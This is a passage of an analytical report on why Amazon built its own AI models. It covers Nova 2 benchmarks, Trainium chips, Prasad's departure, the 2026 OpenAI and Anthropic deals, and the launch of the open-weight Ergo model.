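| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 42.4 | 61.5 | 77.2 | 76.2 |

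Nova 2 Pro was far better than Nova Premier on every test. It beat both rivals at following instructions and customer service, but trailed both in knowledge, science and software engineering. That fits Prasad's remark that his team chose which abilities to favor in each release. According to the report's summary, Nova 2 Pro scored 70.0% on SWE-bench, but it did so with extra computing for each answer and Amazon's own supporting software. Claude scored 82.0% with extra computing.

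Amazon also ran one test of the kind Prasad wanted, a "blind" evaluation on MCP Atlas, Scale AI's test of tool use. Nova 2 Lite completed 24.6% of the tasks, compared with 22.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and 43.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amazon gave no score for Nova 2 Pro.

According to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*, a preview of Nova 2 Pro gained 30 points on the index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put it near the leading group but behind the best models. Running the firm's tests cost about $662 with Nova 2 Pro, 19% less than with Claude Sonnet 4.5 ($817) and 45% less than with Gemini 3 Pro ($1,201).

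Those savings are much smaller than the 75% Amazon had advertised a year earlier. The comparison is not exact, because the 2024 figure came from list prices, while the newer savings also reflect how many tokens each model used. But Amazon had also raised its prices. Nova 2 Pro cost $10 per million output tokens, about three times as much as the first Nova Pro. Amazon's best model lost some of its price advantage as it got closer to its rivals in ability.

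Heath asked Slowe whether it mattered that Nova was not a top model on benchmarks. "In this context, what matters is the Reddit expertness of the model," Slowe replied. His answer is the best support for Prasad's position because it comes from a customer with a real task. But Slowe limited it to that context, and moderation depends unusually heavily on local knowledge. A company that wants help writing software would have more reason to care about the SWE-bench scores.

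### What Prasad said about Trainium

Amazon's chips are another possible reason to build models in-house. If Amazon trains its own models on Trainium, it can find faults in the chips early and rely less on Nvidia. Prasad hardly made this argument in public. He did not mention Trainium in his interview with theCUBE, and neither Heath's column nor the accounts of the IA Summit quote him on it.

Prasad's main comment on the subject came in December 2024, when Jeremy Kahn asked him on stage about AI's demand for energy. In Fortune's recording, Prasad said that Amazon designed chips such as Trainium for better price-performance, which also made building models more sustainable. He said Trainium3, which AWS had announced the week before, was "40% more price performant" than Trainium2.

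AWS's announcement does not support that figure. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) claimed 30–40% better price-performance for Trainium2 than for servers using GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells. For Trainium3, it promised servers with four times the performance but gave no price comparison. SiliconANGLE's *AWS unveils next-gen Trainium3 custom AI chips and cloud Trainium2 instances* (2024) reported that the new chip would be 40% more energy efficient, and Amazon repeated that figure when Trainium3 went on sale a year later. Prasad probably confused energy efficiency with price-performance, although he may have known of an internal estimate. Jassy also spoke of an improvement of about 40% in October 2025, which Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* (2025) described as a performance gain.

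Energy efficiency is the more relevant measure for sustainability. A chip that does 40% more work with the same electricity needs about 29% less electricity for a given job, but total consumption still rises if demand grows by more than 40%. Kahn raised this problem, known as the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. Prasad answered by describing his team's work on smaller models. But if every application comes to use AI, as he expected, total electricity use could easily rise.

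### Does Trainium need Nova?

Amazon trained its first Nova models partly on its own Trainium1 chips, alongside Nvidia's A100 and H100, according to its technical report. It ran training on both kinds of hardware in parallel to make sure the models performed equally well. After an interruption, training on the Trainium machines resumed in 6.5 minutes on average, against a target of 9. These results suggest that Trainium1 could handle a large training job, but Amazon did not say how much of the training ran on it. The Nova 2 report does not name the training chips.

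An in-house team is most useful to a chip designer when outside customers are reluctant to try the product, as they were with Trainium1. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged that weak hardware and poor software made Trainium1 uncompetitive for training frontier models, though the firm thought Trainium2 was a big improvement. Amazon could ask Prasad's group to use Trainium1 anyway and learn from the results.

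But Amazon also had Anthropic to test its chips. Annapurna Labs is the Amazon unit that designs Trainium. Gadi Hutt, a director there, said in Semafor's *Amazon’s Trainium chips to be tested by Anthropic* that the two companies were working together before Amazon invested. In December 2024 they announced Project Rainier, a cluster of hundreds of thousands of Trainium2 chips with more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its latest models. Jassy said in CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* that by October 2025 Anthropic was training its next Claude on 500,000 of the chips and would have 1 million by the end of the year.

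Anthropic's use of Trainium is also better publicity for the chips than Amazon's own. Amazon's staff might use Trainium because their employer makes it, whereas Anthropic also trains on Google's chips and can compare them. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reported that Jassy cited Project Rainier, not Nova, as evidence that was building Trainium's credibility. Trainium can also make Claude cheaper to run, so it doesn't necessarily give Nova a cost advantage.

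Nova can offer Amazon some protection if Anthropic leaves. Jassy said that Trainium2 had "a small number of very large customers", so losing one would hurt. An in-house group would keep using the chips and could share its plans freely with the people who design them. This protection mattered less by 2026, when Amazon could name OpenAI as another major customer for future Trainium capacity. Training Nova on Trainium2 would also have taken up scarce capacity, since the chip was fully subscribed in October 2025.

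## What Amazon did after Prasad, December 2025 to December 2026

On December 17, 2025, about two weeks after Amazon launched Nova 2, Jassy told employees in a memo, which Amazon also published, that Prasad had decided to leave at the end of the year. Jassy credited Prasad with twelve foundation models and gave no reason for the departure. Goldman (2025), in *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership*, called the news somewhat surprising because Prasad had just discussed the new models at re:Invent. But the press had been suggesting for two years that Amazon's AGI work was falling behind.

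Jassy put Peter DeSantis in charge of the AGI group, Amazon's chip development and its quantum computing research. DeSantis had been at Amazon for 27 years, had led AWS's original computing service and had overseen the purchase of Annapurna Labs, the chip unit. Jassy's memo cited "the advantages of optimizing across models, chips, and cloud software and infrastructure". Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher who had joined from the startup Covariant, took over the team that builds the base models.

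Prasad became chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics on October 7, 2026, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). Since leaving Amazon, he does not appear to have spoken publicly about why the company builds its own models. Other people made Amazon's decisions in 2026, so those decisions can show whether his reasons still held after he left, but not whether he believed them.

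### The OpenAI and Anthropic deals

Amazon's largest AI investment of the year went to neither Nova nor Anthropic. On February 27, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership in which Amazon would invest $50 billion. Amazon said it would pay $15 billion first and $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with AWS, and to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. (Companies now measure large orders of AI computing by the electrical power involved.)

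OpenAI also agreed to develop customized models for the applications Amazon offers its customers. In 2024, Jassy had partly justified Nova by saying that outside suppliers were busy, but Amazon's $50 billion investment evidently persuaded OpenAI to do this work. Amazon said the customized models would complement Nova. The arrangement covers Amazon's own developers, so it doesn't replace a service like Nova Forge, but it gives Amazon's product teams another way to get a model that suits them.

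Under a new deal with Anthropic in April, Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones, on top of the earlier $8 billion. Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon described the investment as separate from the spending commitment. Across the two deals, Amazon offered up to $75 billion in new investment, and the two developers pledged more than $200 billion in additional AWS spending.

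Anthropic said that nearly 1 gigawatt of the new capacity would be available by the end of 2026. Its annualized revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion, and the growth had made its service less reliable at busy times. In 2024, Prasad had declined to discuss Anthropic's need for computing power, but by 2026 the company did not have enough.

The deal also weakened the case for using an in-house model to develop Trainium. Anthropic was already using more than one million Trainium2 chips, and Amazon said that engineers from Anthropic and Annapurna talked almost daily about the design of later Trainium chips. But Claude remained available through Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the billions Amazon invested had not given it exclusive rights to sell a leading model.

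### Fewer models, and one larger one

In June, DeSantis told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding workloads. He hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year", according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. Prasad had dismissed benchmark rankings, but DeSantis accepted that Amazon was behind and made catching up a goal. Nova 2 had attracted roughly 50,000 customers by then, so many companies had found a use for a model below the frontier.

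The Next Web also wrote that a US government crackdown had shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models the week before, and that Jassy had reportedly triggered the crackdown. The shutdown illustrates the risk of relying on one supplier. A model of Amazon's own would reduce that risk, but so would a contract with a second supplier, which Amazon now had.

On July 22, Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs in the AGI group but did not say how many. A spokesperson told Millward that building large models remained "one of the most important things we're working on" and that the company was concentrating on the projects that mattered most to customers (*Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, 2026). David Luan, who ran the company's AGI Lab, had left in the preceding months.

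Eight days later, Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, summarized a Business Insider report that, under the new focus, Amazon had begun retiring most of the Nova line. The retired models included Premier, the Reel video generator, the Canvas image generator and Omni, which was less than eight months old. Existing customers could keep using them, but Amazon would no longer prioritize developing them. Some employees called this "KTLO" mode, for "keep the lights on". Resources would go to Abbeel's team, now called Frontier Model Research, which was building one new flagship model.

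This reversed Prasad's "model factory" approach, in which Amazon built many models for different needs. Constantin called the change a retreat. It could equally be a sensible response to rising costs, since a company that spreads its researchers and chips over many models may not produce a strong one.

The retirement of Reel is most relevant to Prasad's claim that Amazon's advertising business urgently needed a video generator. The need may have been real in 2024, and other suppliers may have been able to meet it by 2026. This is plausible because Luma's video generator reached Bedrock only seven weeks after Reel. A temporary shortage of suppliers would justify Reel as a stopgap, but it can't explain why Amazon kept building models after the shortage ended. Amazon's July statement did not mention outside suppliers, so this explanation for the retirement is a guess.

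Prasad's other example, recaps for Prime Video, needs a model that can interpret video, and retiring Reel has no bearing on that.

### What Ergo is

Amazon released its new flagship, Ergo, at re:Invent on December 1, 2026. It is the first open-weight model Amazon has developed itself, and it is designed to write software and carry out long tasks on its own. Customers can use it on Bedrock, or download it for free and modify it under Amazon's license, according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

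Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses 55 billion of them, or 5%, for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into specialized parts and sends each token through a few of them. The model can therefore store a great deal of knowledge with far less computation than if it used every parameter for each token.

On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Its output price is 70% below that of Nova 2 Pro. The million requests that would have cost $1,440 with Nova Pro in December 2024 would cost $1,600 with Ergo, but Ergo produces text more than four times as fast as Nova Pro. Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of long tasks, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job. Amazon (2026) therefore also published the average cost and time per task on one of its internal coding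 tests. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Amazon did not give these figures for Claude or GPT.

### How good is it?

"Ergo is not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models," DeSantis said in his keynote, which Millward quoted. "But it's close." He said it was ahead of the best models from a few months earlier. The table shows seven of the twelve tests that Amazon reported. Scores are percentages except for AutomationBench-AA, which has its own scale. Amazon ran most of the tests itself. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are from the latest generation of closed models, and GPT-5.5 is from the previous one.

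| Test | Type | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Coding, internal to Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Coding, internal to Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 |
| DeepSWE | Coding, public | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding, public | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 9.3 |
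| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding, public | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 13.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science, public | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Professional work, public | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 47.3 |

DeSantis was right about the older models. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on eleven. In June, Nova 2 could not match GPT-5.5 on the hardest work, so Amazon had improved quickly, but by then the leading labs had better models. "Close" is a generous description of the remaining gap. Ergo was slightly ahead of both current closed models on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, but it scored about half as much as they did on FrontierSWE and about a third as much on the science test.

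Ergo beat the other open-weight models on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of the nine public tests. Kimi won the other eight. Amazon drew the internal tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and kept their data out of training. It considers them the most objective measure for that reason, which answers Prasad's old complaint about leaked test questions. Ergo may also have done better on these tasks because Amazon trained it on similar work, as Prasad had described doing with Nova, even though the exact tasks were new to the model. Outsiders can't check this because the tests are private.

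If training on similar work did help, Amazon benefited from owning the model. But Opus 5.5 still beat Ergo by 20 points on Amazon's own coding tasks. An Amazon team that wanted the most capable model would choose Claude, though one with many easier jobs might well choose Ergo.

### Ergo and Amazon's chips

According to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Amazon said it had post-trained Ergo on a mix of chips that included Trainium. This does not show which chips Amazon used for pretraining, or how much of the post-training ran on Trainium. It is therefore weak evidence that Amazon can train a leading model on its own hardware, and Anthropic's use of Trainium is better evidence.

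Ergo is more closely connected to Amazon's chips for inference. According to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), Amazon said it had designed the model together with Trainium3SR, a new inference chip. To answer a request, the model first reads the whole prompt, which it can do largely in parallel, and then writes its answer one token at a time. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) explained that Trainium3 handles the reading and Trainium3SR, which uses a faster type of memory, handles the writing. With both chips, Ergo produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 on Trainium3 alone. Amazon was offering the faster version only as a limited preview and had not announced a price.

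This is the sort of benefit Jassy had in mind when he put models and chips under one executive. Engineers who control both can change the model to suit the chip and don't have to wait for another company to try an unproven product. Ergo gave Amazon a way to demonstrate the chip at its launch. The advantage may be short-lived, since DeSantis said Amazon would also adapt partners' models to Trainium3SR.

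### The reasons Amazon gives now

DeSantis said customers wanted a competitive open model "from a partner they trust" and cited concerns about security, regulation and continuity of supply. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon also said that open weights let customers run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data.

This is a more specific and stronger version of Prasad's argument about choice, because it identifies something missing from the selection. Other US developers had released open-weight models, but Ergo beat the ones in Amazon's comparison on all seven coding tests, so the gap was in quality. There is also evidence of demand. Millward reported that open-weight models' share of traffic on a service run by the data company Databricks rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Anthropic and OpenAI were unlikely to fill the gap by giving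 away their best models.

Amazon's new position on customization is harder to reconcile with its old one. Prasad had promoted Nova Forge by warning that further training an open-weight model causes catastrophic forgetting. A year later, Amazon was encouraging customers to train Ergo further. Customers gain a copy that no supplier can withdraw, but publishing the weights does not by itself prevent forgetting.

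Amazon also benefits if customers run the free model on AWS. It optimized Ergo for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it was unclear how easy it would initially be to run the model elsewhere. Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

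The day after launching Ergo, Amazon extended its partnership with Anthropic. Customers can now run Claude in their own data centers, on equipment that AWS installs and operates, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026). The service is for governments, banks and others that must keep certain data on their premises. Some of them might otherwise have chosen Ergo. A customer who downloads Ergo can modify it and run it without AWS, whereas Claude's users still depend on both AWS and Anthropic. That same week, AWS also announced it was adding OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to Bedrock.

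### Reasons and outcomes

The table covers reasons that came from Prasad, from other Amazon executives and from reporters.

| Reason for building models | Who gave it | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Prasad | Amazon reportedly began retiring most Nova models, then added Ergo as a US open-weight option. Partners supplied more models for Bedrock. |
| Cost and speed | Prasad and Jassy | Ergo cost about as much per token as the first Nova Pro and was over four times as fast. |
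| Missing capabilities, such as video | Prasad and Jassy | Amazon reportedly stopped giving priority to Reel, Canvas and Omni. |
| Customization | Prasad promoted it, though not as an answer about Anthropic | Amazon published Ergo's weights. OpenAI agreed to customize models for Amazon's own products. |
| Frontier capability | Reporters in 2023 and 2024; DeSantis as a goal in 2026 | Ergo passed the previous generation of closed models but trailed the current one on most tests. |
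| Trainium | Jassy, in general terms; Prasad barely mentioned it | Anthropic and OpenAI signed up for as much as 7 gigawatts between them. Amazon designed Ergo together with Trainium3SR. |
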